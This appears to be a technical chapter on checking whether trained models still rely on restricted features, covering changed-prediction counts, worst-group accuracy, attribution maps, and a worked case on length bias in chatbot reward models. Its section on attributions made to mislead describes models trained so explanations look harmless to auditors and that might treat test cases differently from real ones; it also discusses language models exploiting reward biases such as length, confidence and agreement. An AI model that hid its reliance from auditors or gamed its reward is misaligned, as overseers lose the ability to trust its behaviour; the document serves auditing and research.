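After restricting a feature, a supervisor has to check whether the model still uses it. She can do this in four ways, listed from strongest evidence to weakest: change the feature and count the predictions that change, measure accuracy on data where the feature no longer predicts the label, show the model the feature alone, or inspect the model's attributions. Counting changed predictions measures the feature's influence directly, whereas training can alter attributions without changing the model's behaviour.

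### Counting changed predictions

To test whether an X-ray model relies on a hospital tag, the supervisor takes films not used in training, replaces the tag in a copy of each, and counts how many diagnoses change. She doesn't need to know the right diagnoses, since she only compares the model's answers with each other. If she picks the new tags at random from the whole collection, the share of diagnoses that change estimates auQII, the influence measure defined earlier.

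Suppose 60 of 2,000 diagnoses change, a rate of 3%. The usual 95% interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} = 0.03 \pm 0.0075$$

or about 2.3% to 3.7%. This formula is useless when no diagnosis changes, because it gives an interval of zero width. But if the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no changes in $n$ pairs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper limit of $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$. For 2,000 pairs the limit is 0.15%, so a hospital group that reads 100,000 films a year could still have 150 diagnoses that depend on the tag. Getting the limit down to 0.01% would take about 30,000 pairs without a single change.

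Both calculations assume that the pairs are independent. Putting ten different tags on each of 200 films also makes 2,000 pairs. But if a film whose diagnosis changes with one tag changes with all of them, the 2,000 pairs provide only as much information as 200 independent ones, and the interval around 3% widens to 0.6% to 5.4%. The changes may also be concentrated in one group of films, which the overall rate doesn't show. If 50 of the 60 changes fall among 200 borderline films, the tag changes the diagnosis for a quarter of those borderline films.

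The editing itself, rather than the tag, may change some diagnoses. DeGrave and colleagues allowed for this by also swapping random patches of the same size. Suppose swapping such patches on the same 2,000 films changes 45 diagnoses, none of them among the 60 that changed when the tag was swapped. Swapping the tag then changes 0.75 percentage points more diagnoses, with an interval of −0.25 to 1.75, so the tag may matter no more than any other patch. The control edit should resemble the real one. *Peel, Don't Whack* tested suspected shortcuts by comparing their effects with those of simple pixel changes. In that comparison, 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as swapping one background for another of the same type, also counted as shortcuts. None did when compared with other placebo edits.

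Edits that leave the feature in place make the count too low. When *Peel, Don't Whack* used generative models to replace backgrounds, only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed an automatic check changed the type of background. If 30% of edits work and a shortcut decides 10% of predictions, the edits will change only 3% of predictions. The supervisor can inspect a random sample of edits, but if a sample of 50 has no faults, the fault rate could still be as high as 5.8%, by the earlier formula.

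### Small changes and several shortcuts

Counting changed predictions can also miss a shortcut when other shortcuts support the same prediction, as with the applicant's age band recorded in three columns. The model's score may still change. Suppose a core feature and eight shortcuts each add 1 to the score when they favour the right answer and subtract 1 when they don't. If all nine favour the right answer, reversing one shortcut lowers the score from 9 to 7 without changing the prediction.

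*Peel, Don't Whack* found this problem in networks trained on pictures of cats and dogs with eight planted shortcuts. In three of five training runs, a test based on changed predictions found none of the shortcuts. A test based on changes in the score found all eight. It's therefore worth recording how far the score or probability moves, and changing related features both together and one at a time.

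*Belief-Sim* (2026), which studies language models that simulate how susceptible different demographic groups are to misinformation, reports both the share of predictions that change and the average absolute change in probability. On one dataset, removing a shortcut changed 11% of a fully fine-tuned Qwen model's predictions, but none of the predictions of a version with only its head trained. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) estimates a shortcut's strength from the average shift in predictions between edited versions of the same texts. The method needs no labels, so a developer can repeat it on data from a new source. But it averages the shifts before taking the absolute value, so a word that raised half the scores and lowered the other half could seem harmless.

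### From changed predictions to accuracy

The number of changed predictions also limits how much accuracy can fall when the feature changes. A diagnosis that is right on the original film and stays the same on the edited one is still right, so the error rate on edited films is at most the error rate on the originals plus the share of predictions that changed. If the model is wrong on 5% of the original films and changes its prediction on 3%, it is wrong on at most 8% of the edited ones.

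Those figures are estimates, so a theorem in *Peel, Don't Whack* adds allowances for sampling and for faulty edits. For a single type of edit, it gives

$$\text{error after editing} \leq \hat e + \varepsilon + \frac{\hat p + \varepsilon}{1 - \bar\delta}, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

where $\hat e$ is the measured error rate, $\bar\delta$ is an upper limit on the share of faulty edits, and the bound holds with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and 2,000 films for each estimate, $\varepsilon$ is 3.2 percentage points. A faultless sample of 50 edits gives $\bar\delta = 7.9\%$, because the theorem splits the permitted 5% risk of error three ways. The bound comes to 15%, nearly twice the simple sum.

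In tests on bird photographs, the bound held in all 20 cases but was loose: it ranged from 7.8% to 8.9%, while measured errors were 1.6% to 1.8%. It also assumes that the process for accepting edits doesn't favour particular kinds of example, and it covers only the edits the supervisor tried. The certified bounds discussed earlier cover every permitted change to a masked region, but only in fairly small networks.

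### Accuracy where the shortcut fails

Some features are hard to edit convincingly. For example, nobody can show what a patient's film would have looked like on another hospital's scanner. The supervisor can instead collect films in which hospital and disease are unrelated, or in which their relationship is the reverse of the one in training. Reversing the relationship gives a more sensitive test, because a two-class model that uses only the scanner would get every film wrong if the relationship were perfectly reversed, but only half wrong if there were no relationship.

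An evaluation should report accuracy for each group, because average accuracy can rise while worst-group accuracy falls, or the reverse. In the skin-lesion tests by Ghitu and colleagues, the gradient penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 51.7% to 63.0% but lowered the average across groups from 82.0% to 72.5%. On Decoy MNIST, ordinary training had an average accuracy of 63.9% but a worst-group accuracy of only 22.4%.

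Groups are often small, so these figures are imprecise. An accuracy of 80% measured on 100 films has a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 88%. Taking the lowest of several noisy scores also makes a model look worse than it is. With four groups of 100 films and a true accuracy of 80% in each, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 76%.

This test is less direct than changing the feature. A model can improve on the worst group because it has become better at recognising pneumonia, even if the tag still affects its score as much as before. It may also rely on a second shortcut that still works in the new data. DeGrave and colleagues gave the same warning about testing at outside hospitals.

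### Showing the model the shortcut alone

If a model can name the right class from an image that contains only the shortcut, it must have learned the association. The supervisor might put hospital tags on otherwise blank films and compare the model's accuracy with chance. She can also show the model the lungs without the tag.

A model can be highly accurate on the tags alone even if they don't affect its real diagnoses. Suppose a model adds $5$ times the evidence from the lungs to $0.1$ times the evidence from the tag, with both coded as ±1. The tag determines every answer on a blank film, where there is no lung evidence, but it can't change any answer on a complete film.

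Low accuracy doesn't rule out reliance either. A model might use the tag only to interpret an ambiguous shadow, in which case the tag would have no effect without a shadow. Blank films are also unlike anything in training, so a model's answers to them may reveal little about how it handles ordinary films.

### Testing more than one training run

The interval of 2.3% to 3.7% in the first example applies to one trained network. Training usually starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order, and both depend on a number called the seed. A network trained the same way with another seed may rely on the tag much more or much less, and testing the first network on more films can't show this.

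A hospital can test the specific network it plans to install, and test again after any retraining. Showing that a training method works requires training runs with several random seeds. If a method fails in one run out of five, there is a 51% chance that three runs will all succeed, and an 11% chance that ten will. Results can also vary widely between runs. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, three runs of one procedure had worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars that ranged from 64.8% to 76.8%.

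### Attributions the training did not target

Researchers call an attribution map plausible if it highlights what a person would mark as relevant, and faithful if it identifies what affects the model's prediction. If a model diagnoses pneumonia from the hospital tag, a faithful map highlights the tag and is therefore implausible. A map that highlights the lungs instead would look right to a person but misidentify what the model used.

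An attribution penalty trains the model to produce plausible maps under one attribution method, so checking the result with the same method mostly confirms that the penalty was small at the end of training. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) therefore checked their models with other attribution methods in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*. They trained text classifiers to judge whether film reviews were positive, with a penalty that pushed attributions towards the words in human rationales, and repeated each experiment with 15 seeds.

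One version of the penalty acted on attention in the network's last layer. Another acted on attention rollout, which combines attention across all layers, and training had to keep that penalty low even if classification suffered. ALTI and DecompX, which also follow information through the whole network, were not part of training. The middle columns give the chance, in percent, that a word in the rationale gets a higher score than a word outside it. The last gives the F1 score on reviews from a different source:

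| Training | Last-layer attention | Attention rollout | ALTI | DecompX | F1 on new reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 27.9 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 91.0 |
| Penalty on last-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 93.1 |
| Strict penalty on attention rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 89.6 |

The first penalty more than doubled the score it targeted but barely affected most of the others. Ferreira and colleagues found that it changed attributions only in the top layer, so the network could keep using other words in the layers below. The F1 score rose anyway, partly because fewer of the 15 runs did badly. A supervisor who saw only the attention and F1 scores might conclude that the model had improved by relying on the right words, but the other methods give little support for that.

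The strict penalty changed the scores under every method, which is better evidence that the model relied more on the rationales. But it also lowered F1 on new reviews and on reviews like those in training. Restricting a classifier to the highlighted words can evidently deprive it of other useful words.

The input matters as well as the method. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing attributions on inputs that contain the suspected shortcut and for the class that the shortcut favours.

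### When maps and accuracy disagree

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, expected that a network with corrected attributions would also be more accurate on new data. They began with synthetic images containing one or two crosses. In the training images, a small box was in the bottom left corner if there was one cross and in the bottom right if there were two. The test images reversed this. An ordinary network learned to rely on the box and had an AUC of 0 on the test, meaning that it ranked every pair of one-cross and two-cross images in the wrong order.

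One of the corrected networks was trained on images in which the pixels outside the crosses had been shuffled. None of these images contained an intact box, so the network learned to count crosses and did well on the test. Its attribution maps still highlighted the box, possibly because the filters it had learned for crosses also responded to the box's edges. If the box added the same amount to the score in either corner, it would show up in the map, but moving it would not change the score.

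That network was an exception on the synthetic images, where better maps usually went with better accuracy. The relationship disappeared on chest X-rays. The first task was to detect enlarged hearts, and 90% of the patients with the condition came from one collection in training and from another in the test. The second was to detect pneumonia, which was similarly linked to one direction of the X-ray beam in training and the opposite direction in the test. Masks marked the area away from the film's edges in the first task and boxes around the pneumonia in the second.

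The table gives averages over ten seeds. Overlap is the area that the map and the mask share, divided by the total area they cover. Two of the methods used plain gradients in training, so the maps use integrated gradients, which add up gradients between a blank image and the film.

| Training | Enlarged heart, AUC / overlap | Pneumonia, AUC / overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 / 0.33 | 0.20 / 0.05 |
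| Shuffled pixels outside the mask | 0.77 / 0.38 | 0.56 / 0.08 |
| Matching activations (ActDiff) | 0.73 / 0.58 | 0.68 / 0.02 |
| Adversarial matching | 0.68 / 0.32 | 0.62 / 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 / 0.50 | 0.49 / 0.08 |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 / 0.33 | 0.21 / 0.05 |

ActDiff penalises differences between the network's activations for the full image and for a copy in which the pixels outside the mask are shuffled. Adversarial matching trains the network until a second network can't distinguish the two sets of activations. GradMask penalises gradients outside the mask, as the method of Ross and colleagues does, but takes the gradients of the difference between the two class scores.

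ActDiff had the best AUC on pneumonia but the lowest overlap. GradMask raised the overlap slightly, but the network did no better than guessing. When collection and disease were not linked, GradMask still raised the overlap for enlarged hearts from 0.42 to 0.48, while AUC rose only from 0.93 to 0.94. Higher overlap was therefore a poor predictor of whether the network would do better on new patients.

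Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of 0.09 for the table's 0.77 result. Viviano and colleagues also used small samples and large shifts, and they call for tests in other settings before anyone draws strong conclusions. They point out that a shortcut may also lie inside the mask. The direction of the beam affects the whole film, so a network can rely on the right part of the lung and still use the wrong information from it. Low overlap on pneumonia is also partly due to tiny target areas. The results are stronger evidence that maps don't predict accuracy than that they contain no information about reliance.

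### Four measures on the same models

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, compared behaviour and explanations more systematically. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs of other things, such as animals and vehicles, and planted one of three shortcuts:

- A coloured square in the upper left corner.
- A type of background that tended to go with one kind of clothing.
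- A colour cast over the whole image.

The shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images. In the main test the shortcut was random, so with ten classes it matched the correct one 10% of the time. The experiments used two kinds of image network, ResNet18 and a vision transformer, with five seeds per setting and ten for the unguided baseline.

They then compared four additions to the training loss. Two used the outline of the clothing to make altered training images, and two used it to constrain the input gradient:

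| Name in the paper | What it trains the network to do |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Classify a copy that shows only the clothing |
| Uncertainty | Give every class equal probability on a copy with the clothing covered |
| Invariance | Have little attribution outside the clothing |
| Alignment | Have an attribution map that matches the clothing's outline |

The first measure was accuracy when the shortcuts were random. The second was reliance, defined as accuracy on images of the clothing alone minus accuracy on images of the shortcut alone. The third was plausibility, measured mainly by the share of attribution that six methods assigned to the clothing.

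The fourth was fidelity. For each map, Dembinsky and colleagues removed pixels in steps, once from the highest attribution to the lowest and once in the opposite order. If a map is faithful, removing the top pixels should change the prediction early, and removing the bottom ones should change it late. Let $a_k$ be 1 if the original prediction survives step $k$ of the first sequence and 0 if not, and let $b_k$ be the same for the second. With $n$ steps in each sequence, the score is

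$$\sum_k w_k\,(b_k - a_k), \qquad w_k = \left(1 - \frac{k-1}{n}\right)^3$$

so early steps count most. With 20 steps, the first has a weight of 1 and the eleventh a weight of 0.125.

Training on the clothing alone improved behaviour most clearly, raising average accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points, and it also shifted reliance towards the clothing. The two attribution penalties raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points but raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 points. Training for uncertainty rarely helped, and when it reduced accuracy on the shortcut alone, it often reduced accuracy on the clothing too. The benefits of the four additions did not add up when all four were combined.

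Kirichenko and colleagues had found that training a network only on images of birds against plain grey hardly helped on ordinary photographs. Dembinsky and colleagues instead kept the full images in training and added the clothing-only copies. Training on both may have taught their network to handle backgrounds as well as to recognise the clothing.

The gains were largest for corner squares and for backgrounds that strongly predicted the class. Colour casts were hardest to correct, because the tint also covers the clothing. A clothing-only copy of the image leaves out the corner square but keeps the tint, so it still contains the shortcut.

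The gains in plausibility were clear under three methods that, like the one used in training, are based on gradients, and weaker under three that cover up parts of the image. This agrees with what Ferreira and colleagues found in text.

Fidelity did not track accuracy or plausibility. When the background matched the class 95% of the time, training on the clothing alone improved accuracy and reliance, but fidelity fell under all six methods. With the corner square at 95%, the combined loss improved accuracy, reliance and plausibility, but fidelity fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training shifted the maps towards the clothing more than it shifted the network's behaviour. High fidelity does not show that a model uses the right features. An unguided network that used the square could have very faithful maps, because they highlighted the square.

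The images were synthetic, and the paper acknowledges that they simplify real shortcuts. It used only one attribution method in training and didn't tune the combined loss as a whole. For each loss, the main results use whichever of five penalty weights gave the highest accuracy with random shortcuts, although an appendix describes tuning on validation data. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut couldn't use accuracy with random shortcuts to choose the weight.

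Choosing a setting and reporting its score on the same test also inflates the gains. If chance moved each setting's score by about 1 point, the best of five equally good settings would look 1.2 points better than it was. That would be most of the 1.6-point gain from the attribution penalties, but only a quarter of the 4.8-point gain from training on the clothing. The paper reports that other ways of choosing the weight can change which loss looks best, but improvements on one measure still don't reliably carry over to the others.

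### Attributions made to mislead

A developer who wants misleading attribution maps can train a model to produce them, though none of these networks' developers wanted that. Papers by Heo and colleagues (2019), Dimanov and colleagues (2020) and Slack and colleagues (2020) showed that a model's attributions can be made to look harmless while its behaviour stays essentially the same.

This is possible for much the same reason that a model's accuracy doesn't determine how much a feature influences it. An attribution depends on the model's outputs near an input or on altered versions of it. Many functions give the same outputs for real applicants but different outputs elsewhere, so training can select one with the desired attributions. In the small network described earlier, for example, the slope is zero at both tag values, but the output differs between them. Ghitu and colleagues also cite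 findings that two inputs a person can't tell apart can receive opposite attributions.

An outside auditor should give little weight to a lender's report that age has an attribution of zero. Computing the attributions herself is not enough if the lender trained the model with her method in mind. A high attribution for age is a reason to investigate, though Adebayo and colleagues found that attributions can also raise false alarms.

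Stronger evidence comes from pairs of applications that the auditor writes herself after the lender has fixed the model. She needs access to the model that makes the real decisions, and a way to confirm that she is testing that model. The pairs should look like ordinary applications, because a model could treat obvious test cases differently. Comparing some of the answers with the lender's records of real decisions would help detect this. Her result still covers only the features she thought to change, and participants in the study by Adebayo and colleagues did badly when they weren't told what to look for.

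She should also set the pass mark in advance. To be 95% confident that changing age alters fewer than 0.5% of decisions, she can accept at most four changed decisions in 2,000 pairs. A model with a true rate of 0.2% would fail that test about 37% of the time, so an honest lender has a reason to ask for more pairs.

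## A worked case: limiting the influence of answer length on a reward model

Chatbot developers face the same problem when they build a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. They fit it to comparisons in which people choose the better of two answers to a prompt. They then train a language model to write answers that score highly. If length itself raises the score, the language model learns to write longer answers, whether or not the added text is useful.

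A common choice for the reward model is the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Suppose the model adds 0.002 to the score for every token (a word or part of a word). Two equally good answers should be an even choice, but 200 extra tokens add 0.4 to one of the scores, and $\sigma(0.4)$ is 0.60.

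Training on the reward can turn this 60% preference into a much stronger one. Developers usually maximise the reward $r$ minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the original language model. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. With $\beta = 0.1$, an extra 0.4 of reward for the longer answer multiplies the ratio of its probability to the shorter answer's by about 55.

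The preference for length comes partly from the comparisons. In the test data of *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), people chose the longer answer in 66% of pairs. An ordinary reward model matched their choice on 86.8% of the pairs where they chose the longer answer, but on only 39.3% of the pairs where they chose the shorter one.

### What should not matter

Here, length is the restricted feature and useful detail is a core feature, but adding detail makes an answer longer. Changing an answer's length also changes its text, and a score with no statistical dependence on length would not reward the detail that longer answers tend to contain.

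The restriction is easier to state for pairs of answers. Adding words that carry no information should not change which answer the reward model prefers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this for school maths problems: the model should prefer a right answer to a wrong one equally often whether the right answer is concise or wordy. The restriction still lets the model reward a longer answer for explaining more. A developer might want padding to lower the score slightly, but that is a separate requirement.

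### Subtracting a length term

The simplest remedy is to fit the relationship between score and length and subtract it. Suppose each 100 tokens of a typical answer raise the score by 0.5, of which 0.3 comes from useful detail and 0.2 from length itself. A regression on length alone can't separate the two, so it gives a slope of 0.005 per token. The table shows what 200 extra tokens then do to the score:

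| 200 extra tokens of | Original score | Fitted slope subtracted | Only length's own effect subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful detail | +1.0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| Padding | +0.4 | −0.6 | 0 |

Subtracting the whole slope removes the reward for detail and turns the reward for padding into a penalty. To get the values in the last column, the developer has to include a measure of detail in the regression, much as averaging out age requires a model that has separated age from its proxies.

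A fit across many prompts can also go wrong because prompts differ. Suppose essay prompts get long answers with high scores and trivia prompts get short answers with low scores, but length has no effect on score among answers to the same prompt. The fitted slope is still positive, so subtracting the fitted length effect makes the model score shorter answers higher on every prompt.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports a problem of this kind in a 2025 method by Huang and colleagues, which fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. The paper tested the method on five reward models, each of which picked the best of 64 answers to each prompt. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, the average size of the correlation between reward and length across all answers fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But it rose from 0.103 to 0.116 among answers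 to the same prompt, which are the only ones the model has to choose between. The quality of the chosen answers improved for two reward models and worsened for two. On maths problems, one model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

Fein and colleagues subtract a term inside the reward model instead. They average its final activations for wordy right answers and for concise right answers to the same questions, and take the difference as the direction $p$, scaled to length 1. If the last step computes the score as $w^\top h + b$ from activations $h$, removing this direction gives

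$$r' = r - (w^\top p)(p^\top h)$$

The correction therefore depends on how wordy the answer appears in the activations, not on its token count. In the same best-of-64 tests, it reduced the average correlation within a prompt from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.007 on maths. Average maths accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The chosen AlpacaEval answers improved for four of the five reward models and got worse for the fifth.

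### Separate scores for quality and length

*ODIN* builds the separation into training. The reward model has two outputs, a quality score $r^Q$ and a length score $r^L$, and their sum has to predict people's choices. An extra loss term is

$$\big|\rho(r^Q, L)\big| - \rho(r^L, L)$$

where $L$ is the answer's length and $\rho$ is the correlation within a training batch. It pushes the length score to follow length and the quality score not to. Another term keeps the two outputs' weights at right angles. After training, the developer discards the length score and uses only the quality score.

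Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained this model on 22,065 comparisons. The rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's tau) fell from 0.422 to 0.008, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But the new model was still right on 82.4% of pairs where people chose the longer answer and only 45.4% of pairs where they chose the shorter one. These figures imply that it preferred the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model and 66% for people. This is probably because each training batch mixes answers to different prompts, so the loss can remove the overall correlation while leaving much of the preference for the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

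The language models trained on the quality score improved. Chen, Zhu and colleagues plotted GPT-4's ratings of the answers against average length, so that no method could win by writing more. At every length above 210 tokens, their method did better than an ordinary reward model, even when the ordinary model had a length penalty and a cap on extreme rewards. Eight students who compared answers of similar length also preferred the answers from their method.

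Later evidence is less favourable. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues in which separating length into its own output lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. Balancing the lengths of chosen and rejected answers in the training data had the same effects.

### Changing the training pairs

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, try to remove length and other artefacts together, including ones that nobody has listed. They reuse answers from other prompts and label the new pairs by two rules:

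- An answer written for the prompt beats an answer written for a different prompt.
- Two answers written for different prompts tie.

A long, well-formatted answer to the wrong question now loses to a short answer to the right one. The ties counter artefacts even more directly, because a pair that the longer answer originally won can reappear under another prompt as a tie.

The researchers started with 700,000 comparisons, in which about 60% of the chosen answers were longer. After they added new pairs and dropped those that the original model already judged well, they had 2.4 million. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The gain came from difficult chat questions (51.5% to 65.6%) and safety questions (78.5% to 83.9%), while accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The researchers also tried adding the same stock opening phrase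 to 10% of the chosen training answers. The new model was less likely than an ordinary one to pick answers that began with the phrase.

Liu and colleagues argue that their labels eliminate any effect of artefacts on the predicted preference. But a model could satisfy the new labels by checking relevance first and then choosing the longer answer whenever both are relevant. Only the original pairs compare two relevant answers, and length still predicts the winner in those pairs. The results show that training moved the model away from such a rule, but they don't guarantee that it always will. Removing the ties from the training data made little difference to the language models trained on the reward.

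*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) makes closer comparisons with a method called Crome, which generates versions of an answer that improve or worsen one attribute that should matter, such as accuracy, and labels the better version as the winner. It also adds pairs that differ in attributes that should not matter and labels them as ties. For length, a padded copy would tie with the original, while a copy of similar length with an added error would lose. These labels match the restriction well, but the edits have to cover the attributes people care about. Joshi and He found with edited sentences that a model can learn to treat a core feature as irrelevant if the edits never change it.

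Added pairs, like CAIPI's altered copies, only dilute the original association. If the longer answer wins 60% of the original comparisons and half of the added ones, lowering its overall win rate to 51% takes nine added pairs for each original.

### Length-controlled evaluation

Developers often evaluate a language model by having another model compare its answers with those of a fixed baseline. This judge may also prefer long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrects for length after the judge has chosen. As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it, the method fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the instruction and the difference in length. In simplified form:

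$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\big(a_{\text{model}} + c_{\text{instruction}} + b\,\Delta_{\text{length}}\big)$$

The evaluator then sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted chance of winning over all instructions. If a model wins 60% of comparisons only because the length term adds 0.4, its corrected win rate is 50%. According to *RainbowPO*, this correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98.

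The correction can reverse a comparison between methods. Liu and colleagues trained the same language model with three reward models and compared its answers with GPT-4's:

| Reward model | Plain win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.1% | 33.5% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 37.1% | 48.3% | 1,559 |
| RRM | 43.3% | 52.5% | 1,723 |

ODIN does worse than the ordinary reward model on the plain win rate but much better on the corrected one. RRM does best on both, which is stronger evidence than a lead that depends on the correction.

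Setting the length term to zero has the same weakness as subtracting a fitted slope. If a language model's answers are longer where they contain more useful information, the regression can attribute some of the resulting wins to length and remove them. The method also corrects only for length, so a model could score better by switching from padding to bold text or unjustified confidence. Lamparth and colleagues point out that the benchmark doesn't report such changes.

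### Padded answers and length-matched pairs

To test a reward model directly, Fein and colleagues collected a right and a wrong answer to each maths problem. The right answers averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. They then had a language model pad the right answers to an average of 477 words. A reward model from 2023 did no better than chance when the right answer was concise but usually scored the right answer higher when it was padded, so its apparent skill on the padded answers came from their length.

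Several newer models had the opposite fault and preferred a concise wrong answer to a padded right one more often than they should. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. The overall correlation between reward and length would not have revealed this fault, since one of the newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, had a positive correlation of 0.267 on the broader RewardBench 2. Removing the length direction reduced both faults, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

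Padding tests are not enough on their own, because a reward model that scored answers at random would favour neither padded nor concise ones. Testing the model on pairs of nearly equal length shows whether it can identify the better answer without relying on length. A model should do well on these pairs and give similar results with and without padding.

### What the language model learns instead

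A reward model that passes both tests can still produce a bad language model, because training changes which answers it has to score. Lamparth and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on the Skywork-Llama-8B reward, minus a fixed penalty for every 100 tokens. They repeated each setting with four seeds:

| | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
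| Accuracy, multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy, open trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Right answers dropped when the user objects | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The larger penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became less accurate on open questions and more confident. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, by analogy with image models that switch from one shortcut to another. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew mostly because accuracy fell by 15 points, while confidence rose by only 4. The accuracy figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52%.

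The experiment is better evidence about strong length penalties than about removing length bias. The penalty was a fixed amount rather than an estimate of the reward model's length effect, so it may have far exceeded that effect. Lamparth and colleagues also didn't test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the change.

Their theory suggests a simple mechanism. Suppose the features of the original language model's answers follow a normal distribution, in standard units, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. If the developer removes a length reward of $b$ per unit, the average of any other feature changes by

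$$-\frac{b\,\rho}{\beta}$$

where $\rho$ is that feature's correlation with length in the original model's answers. Phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" take words, so confidence may well have a negative correlation with length. It would then rise when the length reward disappears, even if the reward for confidence stays the same. Useful detail has a positive correlation with length, so it would fall.

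The same edit to a reward model can therefore improve one language model and harm another, depending on how length relates to quality in their answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish these outcomes, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. They surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none reported enough about the trained language model to establish that a bias had disappeared without another replacing it.

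Reward models already favour confident answers. Fein and colleagues found that putting an expression of doubt before the right answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Removing an uncertainty direction reduced this bias in all five reward models. A developer who shortens answers could also apply this correction, then check after training whether stated confidence matches accuracy.

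**Agreement with the user.** In the penalty experiment, the model's rate of abandoning right answers under pressure did not change significantly. That rate was already 65% before training, which may have left little room for an increase. There is still some reason to check, because agreement and length are related. Eight language models gave 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and the answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. Agreement is also hard to remove. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models in Fein and colleagues' tests preferred it in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions they otherwise got right. Removing a linear direction for agreement couldn't reduce these rates without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

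Lamparth and colleagues did not measure formatting in the penalty experiment, so we don't know whether the model began to use more of it. Formatting is a plausible substitute for length, since bold marks and exclamation marks add few tokens and a length penalty barely discourages them. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats bold marks, exclamation marks, paragraph breaks and length as biases to correct. An audit that Lamparth and colleagues cite found that the Skywork reward model also favoured invented quotations and triple spaces between words.

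Newer methods try to correct for several attributes at once. *BiasReducer* (2026) learns which attributes a reward model is sensitive to, ranks them by influence on each new dataset, and adjusts the weights of the final scoring layer. The paper reports consistent improvements in robustness. But these methods still leave some attributes uncorrected, so a developer would also need to check the trained language model's answers.

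Lamparth and colleagues recommend comparing language models trained with and without the correction, from at least two different starting models, and reporting quality, length, confidence and agreement for each. The comparison should also record how widely the reward scores vary. Halving every score has the same effect on training as doubling $\beta$, which keeps the language model closer to its starting point. If a correction shrinks the scores, answers may be shorter only because the model has learned less from the reward.
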